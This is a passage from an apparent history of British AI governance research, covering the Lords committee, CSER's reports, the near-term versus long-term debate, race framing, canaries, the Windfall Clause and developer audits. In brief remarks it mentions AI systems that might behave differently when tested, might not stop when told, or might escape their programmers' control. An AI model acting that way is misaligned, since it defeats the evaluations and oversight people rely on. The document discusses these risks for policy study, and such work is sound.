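This was a defensible reading of the evidence in 2017, though the members had also visited DeepMind, the London AI company, whose stated aims included building the first general-purpose learning machine. It soon looked less secure. Ten months after the committee reported, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 had begun to answer questions, summarise and translate without being trained specifically for any of these tasks. It did them badly, but training it only to predict the next word had produced several different abilities. The committee had sensibly limited its inquiry to the systems then in use, but it was wrong to treat the lack of progress so far as a guide to how soon politicians would need to think about general systems.

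The House of Lords returned to the subject in a debate on superintelligence on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Some of the concerns were familiar. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, spoke about national security, deepfake images and fraud.

The 2018 committee thought it was too early for laws specific to AI, but it asked the government to convene a global summit with other leading AI countries to agree on norms for developing and using the technology. This was more hopeful about international cooperation than anything the committee had heard from CSER.

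### The government's reply

Two ministers, Sam Gyimah and Margot James, replied to the Lords Select Committee's AI report on 27 June 2018, welcoming it in their covering letter as timely and "well-informed" (Gyimah and James, 2018). The UK government's full response, *AI in the UK* (2018), came out the next day. It was broadly supportive, according to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), and relied heavily on three new bodies: an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

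Gyimah was the minister for universities and research, so the proposed condition on research grants fell within his responsibilities. But broad support for a long list of recommendations does not mean adopting any one of them, and the new bodies were not a response to the committee. The government had announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, while the committee was still hearing witnesses. The institutes informed a parliamentary committee and ministers praised the committee's work, but there is no record that ministers changed the rules on research funding as a result.

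### Readers in America and Europe

The report's influence abroad is harder to trace, partly because officials elsewhere had already taken up the subject. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions an American congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report that had all raised the threat of malicious use, though its authors thought a comprehensive analysis was missing. Any later American interest in the subject might therefore have started in Washington.

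The report's most direct contact with policymakers came through Jack Clark, one of its main authors. In June 2019 he testified on behalf of OpenAI to the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives about synthetic media, meaning images, sound and text made by AI. OpenAI had withheld its GPT-2 model four months earlier for fear of misuse, and it listed the hearing in its account of the GPT-2 experiment. A briefing like this is weaker evidence of the report's influence than a law or a budget would be. Congress was already worried about fake videos, and Clark was there to represent OpenAI.

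Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a study of malicious uses of AI in November 2020 with a United Nations crime research institute and the security company Trend Micro. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published its own survey of threats to AI systems the following month. These studies show that European agencies had come to regard the misuse of AI as part of their ordinary work, but not who convinced them. By then the agencies could also draw on several years of deepfakes and a large body of research into attacks on AI systems.

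### CSER's 59 options for governments

In August 2019, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a report for governments, the first in a planned series on managing global catastrophic risks. It dealt only with how governments could understand these risks; later reports would cover prevention, preparation and response. It listed the "malicious or accidentally harmful use" of AI among the risks, along with pandemics, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and damage to the climate and natural world, but did not list superintelligence.

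The researchers thought governments understood these risks poorly because politicians have little incentive to look far ahead, especially when powerful interests would lose from a change. They also blamed civil services, which may be slow to notice new problems, short of technical experts, bad at managing risk or unimaginative. The report offered 59 options in five groups: better risk management, better decisions about the future, a combined view of extreme risks, better use of forecasting and similar methods, and more scientific expertise inside government. The centre called the chance of a catastrophe in the next 20 years uncertain, and none of the options required officials to agree on how likely one was.

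This list was more practical than the malicious use report's because a civil service could do most of the work itself. But it had 59 options rather than four recommendations, which made it harder for a minister to remember and let a busy department choose the easy ones. Better understanding is also only useful if somebody acts on it, a weakness shared by the 2014 request for horizon scanning.

Des Browne, who was British defence secretary until 2008, endorsed the report but could not commit the government to anything. He said in the University of Cambridge's announcement that leaders "can, and must, act now" to understand these risks better, and that they had no time to wait for political systems to reform. The centre's own summary makes the same argument in very similar words, so his statement adds his authority but not an independent assessment.

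The press reported the findings more harshly than CSER had expressed them. Knapton (2019), in *Telegraph covers new report*, wrote that the researchers accused "the government" of failing to prepare for dangers such as programmers losing control of AI systems. CSER's *Kelsey Piper at Vox wrote up our new policy report* quoted Piper's conclusion that national governments did not really have a plan to prevent a global catastrophe. Catherine Rhodes, CSER's executive director, had been less critical of Britain's government. She thought it was ahead of others in assessing national risks, horizon scanning and talking to academics, but still needed new approaches to global catastrophes.

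## 2018 to 2020: the argument that near-term and long-term concerns share policies

CSER left superintelligence off its list of risks in 2019. This was probably prudent, because many of the people whose help the institutes needed were tired of the subject. Existing AI was nowhere near superintelligent but already caused problems. Baum (2016) described how poorly many AI researchers had received the talk of superintelligence that followed Bostrom's book, and Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The Lords committee said something similar in 2018, and *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a later House of Lords view that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

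Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere argued that the same policies would often help with both near-term and long-term concerns about AI. They were replying to the complaint that discussing superintelligence draws policymakers' attention away from privacy, lost jobs and software that treats black and white prisoners differently. The complaint plausibly assumes that this attention is limited.

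### What the two camps could share

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, called the near-term faction "presentists" and the long-term faction "futurists", and thought their dispute was a poor use of attention. Baum argued that both could support technical research on making any AI more beneficial, and policies to improve the effects of all AI, without first agreeing on which kind of AI mattered more.

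In January 2018, Viktoriya Krakovna wrote for the Future of Life Institute that near-term and long-term concerns compete little for money or talent because they attract different people. Someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to work on biased algorithms than on superintelligence in any case. Krakovna accepted that the two concerns might compete for media attention, but thought the long-term camp could, in theory, give up nearly all of it.

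The best-known statement of the argument is *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a short article by Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. They called the divide between the two sets of concerns a mistake, mainly because the development of technology depends heavily on its own history, so decisions made now may limit later choices. They argued that researchers worried about the distant future should therefore care about today's research directions, policies and collaborations, and that researchers worried about the present could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

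The overlap is easiest to see in research. Better methods for understanding how AI systems reach their outputs would help a parole board tell whether its software relies on something it should ignore, such as a postcode that stands in for race. They would also help the developer of a far more capable system tell what that system is aiming at. Norms and institutions can carry over too. A researcher used to asking who might suffer from a project will probably ask the same question about a more powerful one. A regulator that starts with parole software will build up inspectors, legal powers and working relationships with companies that it will still have when the software improves.

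The exchange slightly favors the long-term camp, though, because it gains institutions it may badly need one day. The forecasts that the near-term camp gets in return are little help to someone denied a loan this year by a faulty program.

### Four distinctions instead of one

Attempts to reconcile the near-term and long-term camps assume that there are two camps. Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre doubted this in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They found that people used the two labels for several different things, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree.

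Capabilities concern the machine. Parole software exists, and a machine that outperforms people at everything does not.

Impacts are classified by when the consequences occur. Parole software already exists, but if courts used biased versions for decades, the resulting inequality might be very hard to reverse. A current capability can therefore have a long-term impact, a combination that the usual "near-term" and "long-term" labels don't cover.

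Certainty refers to how well people understand a problem. Researchers have documented bias and breaches of privacy in detail. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there, he said, so he did not see how anyone could work on the problem productively.

Extremity refers to the size of the harm. FHI's 2018 research agenda explicitly focused on extreme risks, so a wrongly refused loan would fall outside it even if the harm were certain.

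Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that much of the hostility came from a conflict between focusing on the largest possible harms and focusing on the most certain ones, because the largest are usually the least certain. People also disagree about values, such as whether to help the worst off first, and about facts, such as how fast AI will improve. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" hid these disagreements. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about whether it was important, and possible, to do useful work on the problem now.

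The distinctions are also useful outside universities. An official who dismisses a risk as "too long-term" might mean that it is decades away, that it depends on a machine nobody has built, or that nobody can show it is real. A researcher would need to answer each objection differently. Specialists in AI ethics also took the paper seriously. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* repeated its point that an artificial divide stops each community from noticing relevant work by the other.

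Prunkl and Whittlestone said that most of their own research concerned the medium- to long-term impacts of AI that already existed or soon would, because others had neglected these. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, also from Cambridge, recommended looking 5 to 15 years ahead, in the hope that effects in this period would be near enough to predict and far enough off to influence.

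### The warning about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned against describing AI development as a race between companies or countries, a description that both camps had reason to oppose. They worried about the description as well as any actual race. A company that thinks it is behind has a reason to skimp on safety and resist regulation, and governments that think this way may be more likely to come into conflict.

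If two countries each believe the other is about to win the AI race, both may rush and skip tests, even if neither is close. Skipping tests would hurt the users of today's products, and it would be an even worse habit for builders of more dangerous systems. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute in 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about a later race to build general AI, in which competitors might think there could be only one winner. He suggested cooperation, shared expertise and models for a joint international project.

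American policy has moved the other way. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, one of President Trump's first acts in 2025 was an order to sustain America's "global AI dominance", and his adviser David Sacks justified selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates by citing the need to win the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. That article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it partly reflects his own view of what happened after his warning. Also in Cambridge, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published a collection of essays in June that again argues against treating AI as a contest that one side must lose.

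### Testing before deployment

Suppose a law requires an independent test before anyone may deploy an AI system in a sensitive area. A prison service wants software that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. The testers run the software on old cases whose outcomes they know. It wrongly marks as high risk 300 of 1,000 black prisoners who did not reoffend, compared with 150 of 1,000 white prisoners who did not reoffend. The regulator can refuse approval until the developer fixes the problem, and the prisoners benefit at once.

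Now suppose a company wants to release a system that can do most office work. The testers would check different things, such as whether it helps a stranger plan an attack on a power station and whether it stops when somebody tells it to. But the law already exists, and so do the inspectors, their right to examine a company's product, and the general expectation that a bad result delays a launch. This is the argument of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh at its most convincing. (Researchers from both universities went on to propose specific tools for checking developers in 2020.)

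An institution that tests systems before deployment would suit both present and future harms, but a test that works for parole software may not work for a very capable system. Parole software hurts nobody until a prison uses it, but a very capable system might do harm while its developer was still training it or using it privately, in which case a test before deployment would come too late. Bostrom had also warned that a very capable machine might behave differently during a test, which is not a concern with parole software.

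Other policies mostly address only one set of concerns. Suppose governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train any AI system. Someone worried about losing control of a superintelligence would welcome the extra time. But the cap would do nothing about biased parole software, which can run on an ordinary laptop, and it might delay useful advances such as better medical diagnosis. Conversely, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which helps people now but on some views would do nothing about existential risk.

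Legislators have already faced a choice of this kind. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues recount that he was concerned about the burden on companies and argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

### Three objections

Critics have good reason to fear that a shared policy would come to favour long-term concerns. A testing agency might have ten inspectors and far more work than they could do. If extinction is so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs everything else, as some philosophers at the institutes argued, the inspectors should always work on extinction first. That argument sets no obvious limit on the time they should spend on it, so near-term concerns such as parole software would get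 only whatever time was left.

Critics have also questioned who sets the priorities. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, complained that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate and encouraged countries to race. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives while existing models urgently need governing. Some criticism came from inside the institutes. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) summarise a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that described the original approach to existential risk as elitist and methodologically limited, and called for more democratic methods.

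Swoboda and colleagues replied that attention is not always fixed, and that concern about extreme risks can strengthen the case for regulating AI now. That is reasonable, but an agency's inspectors have a fixed number of hours until the next budget, and Prunkl and Whittlestone offered no rule for dividing those hours between near-term and long-term concerns. An agency could protect its work on present harms by reserving staff for it, which would be easy to write into law at the start and much harder to add later.

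Another objection is that the near-term label may hide the real motive from officials. Baum advised that emphasising near-term AI would often be advantageous, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 study, tested public messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. These results give campaigners who care only about extinction a strong incentive to talk about other concerns.

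Emphasizing bias isn't necessarily deceptive, since a testing law really would help prisoners. But an official who thinks bias is the law's whole purpose might staff the new agency with employment lawyers, and might stop trusting the law's advocates after learning what they had in mind. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave good advice on this, which was to state one's assumptions openly and explain the reasons for them. They praised Dafoe for stating FHI's focus on extreme risks at the beginning of its research agenda, but thought he could also have explained the reasons for it. Their advice was for researchers talking to one another, but it applies at least as well to researchers talking to ministers.

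A policy that suits both camps may be too weak for either. People who disagree about the purpose of a test can easily agree that there should be one, and then settle for a test that cannot stop anything. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, however, thought that agreement without a shared purpose could be a strength. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their proposal, the two communities could make an "incompletely theorized agreement", supporting the same project while leaving their deeper disagreements unsettled. Stix and Maas thought such collaboration had been key to the policy successes of earlier groups of experts.

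This argument works well for getting a policy onto the agenda, but less well for drafting the law. Drafters have to decide which systems the law covers and what counts as failing a test, and the answers depend on what the test is for. The Trust & Technology Initiative made a more modest claim that avoids this objection. It wanted more work between the two extremes, but did not ask every group to do it. Shared policies would then be a minimum, and each camp could still ask for stronger measures.

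### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

For years both sides argued, without much evidence, about whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times. The participants then rated various risks.

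Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, and in the first experiment it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

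One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third, larger experiment found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. The second experiment's result was probably noise, but the paper's title still overstates its mixed findings.

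The experiments tested what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. The critics are at least as worried about what governments fund and whom they consult. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point: the results count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Swoboda and colleagues did look at political behaviour, and found that leaders continued to act on current harms. They cited Newsom's bills and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that concern about extinction did not stop governments from dealing with present harms. Nobody can tell from them whether governments would otherwise have done more. (One of the authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential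 risk, and Prunkl was another.)

Recent surveys suggest that the near-term and long-term camps are less separate than the argument implied. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate such risks, so some must have held both opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities of AI systems. These results don't suggest two opposing factions, though neither survey tested whether concern about one risk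 reduces concern about another.

### Artificial canaries

In 2014 Beckstead and Ord asked the government to do horizon scanning but did not name any warning signs. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone set out a method for finding such signs, which they called canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Etzioni had already used the word by early 2020, in an article on how to tell whether AI was about to destroy civilisation. The idea directly links near-term and long-term concerns, because officials can monitor a capability today for signs of a larger change later.

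In this method, experts first list the milestones on the way to an important event. They then draw a map with arrows between the milestones, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B possible. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that block everything beyond them.

One of the two uses Cremer and Whittlestone sketched was to warn of more effective election manipulation. The organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask which technical limits still hold them back. They might answer that voters soon notice they are chatting with a program and leave. Specialists in language and machine learning would then map the advances that would make such programs more convincing, and regulators could monitor progress towards them.

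The other was to warn of AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Starting from interviews with 25 experts about the limits of existing methods, the two authors drew a map themselves and found three candidates:

- representing a situation as separate parts that the system can recombine
- storing knowledge flexibly and reusing it
- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as somebody's intentions

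A warning was supposed to start a public discussion in which citizens likely to be affected would meet experts and help decide what to do. This partly answers the complaint that a small group sets the agenda. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that a wrong map could waste attention, that a good one might help developers make faster progress, and that the method assumes some delay between the warning and the event. They still thought a structured guess was better than the unstructured guesses officials would otherwise rely on.

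Within two years, chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, so the supposed bottleneck in election manipulation had largely gone. Manipulation on a vast scale has not visibly followed, which suggests that something else was also holding it back. In their map of human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar and mathematical reasoning would depend on the first of their three canaries. But language models became fluent and then good at mathematics while researchers were still debating what representations the models had inside them, so an official watching for that canary would have seen the later milestones first.

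## 2018 to 2020: from a research agenda to tools for checking AI developers

At Oxford, the question of what to put in a law that could serve both near-term and long-term concerns fell mainly to FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said the centre had almost a dozen people. GovAI's annual report for 2018 thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding. Over the next two years, its members went from listing questions to proposing steps that a company or standards body could take.

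### Dafoe's questions

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) described the field as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. He asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could build systems within 6 to 24 months that outperform people at things like hacking, persuasion, strategy and perhaps AI research. The laboratory doesn't know which of these abilities will come first or how to build the systems safely. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out beforehand what they would advise the laboratory and governments to do.

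Dafoe divided the work into three parts, which he compared to building a new city. Research on the technical landscape deals with what AI may be able to do, how soon, and with what data and computing power, much as a city's planners need to know the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics examines how governments, companies and the public may compete or cooperate, like developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city. Research on ideal governance considers what everyone would build if they could cooperate, the equivalent of the city's master plan. He admitted that this last part was the least developed.

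Dafoe recommended hardly any laws. He wrote that government and company leaders were asking for guidance, but scholars had barely studied the subject. Many of the political questions also depended on technical ones that nobody had answered. For instance, states can't police an agreement to build only safe systems unless outsiders can tell whether a system is safe. Dafoe declined to rank his questions because he thought researchers should work on many of them at once, choosing according to their skills and interests. This was good advice for a new academic field, but it gave ministers little to act on beyond funding the research.

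Some of the questions were close to proposals. Dafoe sketched four international bodies of increasing power: one that sets safety standards, one that also rules on breaches so that states can impose sanctions, one that can enforce its own rulings, and one that controls the dangerous technology outright. He thought the first was almost certainly feasible. He expected countries to cooperate more readily if they could check compliance easily, publicly and quickly, but such checks looked difficult for AI. He also suggested that people might more easily agree to share AI's wealth before they knew who would own it. By April 2020 researchers from the same circle had written about standards, sharing the wealth and checking developers' claims.

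### An index of Chinese AI

Policymakers in Washington were already following China's progress in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year by 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used his own translations of Chinese documents to correct what he saw as common mistakes about the plan.

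One mistake was to think that China was winning. Ding tested this with an AI Potential Index, on which the United States scored 33 and China 17. The index estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capability from four drivers of progress: hardware, data, research, and the commercial AI industry. For each driver, Ding chose something he could count and calculated the country's share of the world total, then took the simple average of the four shares.

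China was ahead only in data. Some people, including the chief operating officer of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, thought data was the driver that mattered most. But for China to draw level on Ding's index, data would have to be more than four times as important as each of the other drivers.

Ding acknowledged that the numbers behind the index were shaky. He could not find comparable figures for how much data each country held, so he used the number of mobile phone users instead. By one source's figures, Chinese AI firms had raised $2.6 billion and American ones $17.2 billion, which put China at 15% of the American level. Another source's figures were $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion, or 65%. China's share of the world's funding for AI startups was also changing fast, rising from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Ding called the index a first estimate and told readers to pay more attention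 to the relative sizes of the scores than to their exact values.

An index of this kind measures the inputs to AI development, which are a poor guide to how many months or years one country is behind another. Ding noted that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the most advanced algorithms developed elsewhere. A country with half the leader's resources can stay fairly close behind by doing this, as China still does in 2026.

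Ding also found that China's approach was less centralised than outsiders supposed. Local governments and companies had made AI plans before the State Council did, and they were pursuing their own interests. People in China were also discussing safety. A book from the research institute of Tencent, another large technology company, called for "strong regulations" on AI, though other Chinese leaders in the field dismissed such talk. These findings weakened the argument that safety rules should be opposed because China would never consider them.

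The evidence that people in Washington used Ding's work is stronger than the evidence that it changed anyone's mind. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Allen (2019) thanked Ding and several others for translating Chinese publications on AI. In June 2019 Ding testified before the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. American officials would have studied Chinese AI without Oxford's help, but they needed people who had read the Chinese publications.

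### How a voluntary standard can bind a company

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, examined the most modest of Dafoe's international bodies, one that sets standards, and pointed out that it more or less existed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE were already writing standards for AI. These are voluntary documents in which experts agree on how to make a product or run a process.

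Cihon distinguished between network standards and enforced standards. Manufacturers adopt network standards without enforcement because a common system makes their products more valuable. A phone that can call every other phone, for example, is worth more than one that can call only its own model. Enforced standards, such as limits on pollution, need somebody to make compliance worthwhile, because a factory that ignores them saves money while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Most safety standards for AI would be of this second type.

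Suppose ISO publishes a standard requiring AI systems that read medical scans to fail safely when an image is unclear. A group of German hospitals writes the standard into its purchasing contracts. To win the business, a South Korean developer pays an independent certifier to inspect its work, although no Korean law requires this. Regulators in other countries then base their own rules on the standard, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement requires members to use international standards in technical regulations where suitable ones exist. The developer can still ignore the standard, but it would lose a growing share of its market. The trade agreement helps the standard spread, but governments signed it long ago for other reasons and don't have to negotiate a new one. In an article for the United Nations University, Cihon noted that standards have spread by all these routes before.

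Cihon's best example was ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certifying a single site could cost more than $100,000. Companies paid because a certificate improved their reputation with regulators. Cihon added that the standard had clearly not solved the world's larger environmental problems, and he did not expect standards for AI to achieve more.

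Developers face less pressure to comply with standards when their work is further from a sale. A hospital can refuse to buy an uncertified scanner, but a laboratory that trains a very capable system and keeps it for its own use has no customer who could demand a certificate. This situation was among those that most worried people at FHI. Cihon thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear unless AI researchers made a concerted effort to write one. In 2019 the leading laboratories that shared his concerns were conspicuously absent from the standards committees, and he urged them to join.

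In December 2023 ISO and its sister body for electrical standards published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Independent certifiers can audit compliance with it. It is less clear whether standards have moved much closer to addressing the safety of advanced systems. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still described international work as concentrating on market efficiency and ethical concerns, but it took this description from Cihon's 2019 report. There may also soon be too many standards, and a company that can choose among several will probably choose the easiest. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warned of overlaps and divergences between standards.

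### A promise to share an enormous profit

In December 2019 six members of the Oxford group proposed a contract in which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019, *The Windfall Clause*). They meant profits that a firm could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money would help people everywhere, especially those harmed by AI, for instance by losing their jobs.

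The payment works like income tax, with rates that rise in steps, but the steps are set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

O'Keefe and colleagues took the example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they assumed a gross world product of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The first step ends at $268 billion, and the firm owes nothing on that. The next step ends at $2.68 trillion, so the firm owes 1% of the $2.412 trillion in between, or $24.12 billion. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit. The same rates give these payments at other levels of profit:

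| Annual profit | Share of gross world product | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.07% | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 0.4% | $7.32 billion | 0.7% |
| $5 trillion | 1.9% | $488.12 billion | 9.8% |
| $30 trillion | 11.2% | $6.45 trillion | 21.5% |

The lowest bracket that requires payment is meant to produce small sums as a firm approaches windfall profits, partly to test whether the clause works. It starts low enough to include firms that have made no breakthrough. The oil company Saudi Aramco made a profit of about $161 billion in 2022, when gross world product was about $101 trillion, so it would have owed roughly $600 million.

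The clause is cheap to sign because the profits are so unlikely. If a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, signing would cost it about $650 million in present value, discounting future payments at roughly 10% a year. O'Keefe and colleagues compared this with the $414 million that the most generous American company gave away in 2015. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because it sets the cost of all future years against a single year of giving.

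They used the same low expected cost to answer a legal objection. American directors must act in their company's interest, and giving away half a trillion dollars seems to conflict with that duty. But courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, recently valued at $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later brought him $5.3 billion. That sum would have been an absurd reward from a company of that size, but the grant was reasonable given what the options were worth at the time.

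A more basic objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, but replied that a clause needs the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority, and that it could send money abroad, which most taxes don't do. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly presented the clause as a voluntary middle way.

*The Windfall Clause* also raises the concern that firms would find a way to avoid paying, which seems the more serious problem. A promise that costs almost nothing in 2019 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year when it falls due, and by then the firm would be rich enough to hire any lawyer and perhaps to influence any government. No major AI company is known to have signed the clause. OpenAI adopted a related idea in 2019 when it capped its investors' returns, but it abolished the cap when it restructured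 in 2025, long before anyone could have reached it.

### Why a developer's word was not enough

When a company signs a clause, adopts a standard or publishes ethical principles, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is keeping its word. By 2020 more than 80 organisations working on AI had published principles, and critics spoke of "ethics washing". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), published that April, set out ways to make such promises checkable. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin had led the report on malicious use two years earlier, and Brundage was now at OpenAI. The new report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and had 59 authors from 30 institutions.

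*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) compared AI with air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft because inspectors, laws, technical records and accident investigators back up the manufacturer's safety claims, not because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety. AI had little of this support. A hospital could not check a promise that translation software kept patients' records private, and a regulator might be unable to reconstruct why a driverless car had crashed. Nor could a developer confirm that its competitors were testing their systems properly. Effective checks would also ease the pressure to race, since a cautious company could see that its rivals were being careful too.

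Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, an inspector could test the claim "No employee can read the records that users upload", but "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to check.

At least 16 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google or the chip maker Intel. They knew what was practical inside a company, but their affiliations put them in a slightly awkward position to design checks on companies. Most of the ten recommendations are for voluntary action, and the only one aimed solely at governments is to spend money.

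### Checks by people

An outside audit is the most familiar mechanism. A developer has legitimate reasons to keep some information from the public, such as trade secrets, personal data and methods that criminals could use, but it can also use these reasons as excuses to avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor can look at the confidential material and report whether the developer's claims are true. The auditor could be a public body with power to punish, another government agency or a private firm. In a weaker version, the company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

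Brundage and colleagues did not think anyone yet knew how to audit an AI system well, so they asked only for a task force to study how to do it and who should pay. An auditor paid by the company it inspects may hesitate to upset that company. They hoped that concern for reputation would help, as it does in accounting, and also considered licensing auditors. Even an honest audit shows only whether a company meets the chosen standard, so a company can pass if the standard leaves out an important danger.

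On 3 December 2026, President Trump's AI task force met six companies, and they agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and there is no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies had signed an accord with Trump in September, and the task force had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The new deadlines cover four of the accord's main goals, but the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quoted Semafor.

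*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gave dates in January for the standards on companies' controls, so, oddly, the auditors are supposed to be in place before the standards are. Until the standards are ready, the auditors may have little to measure a company against except its own promises. The arrangement resembles the private audits that Brundage and colleagues described in 2020, but there is no evidence that the White House got the idea from them. Companies have hired outside auditors to check their accounts for well over a century, and that is a more obvious model.

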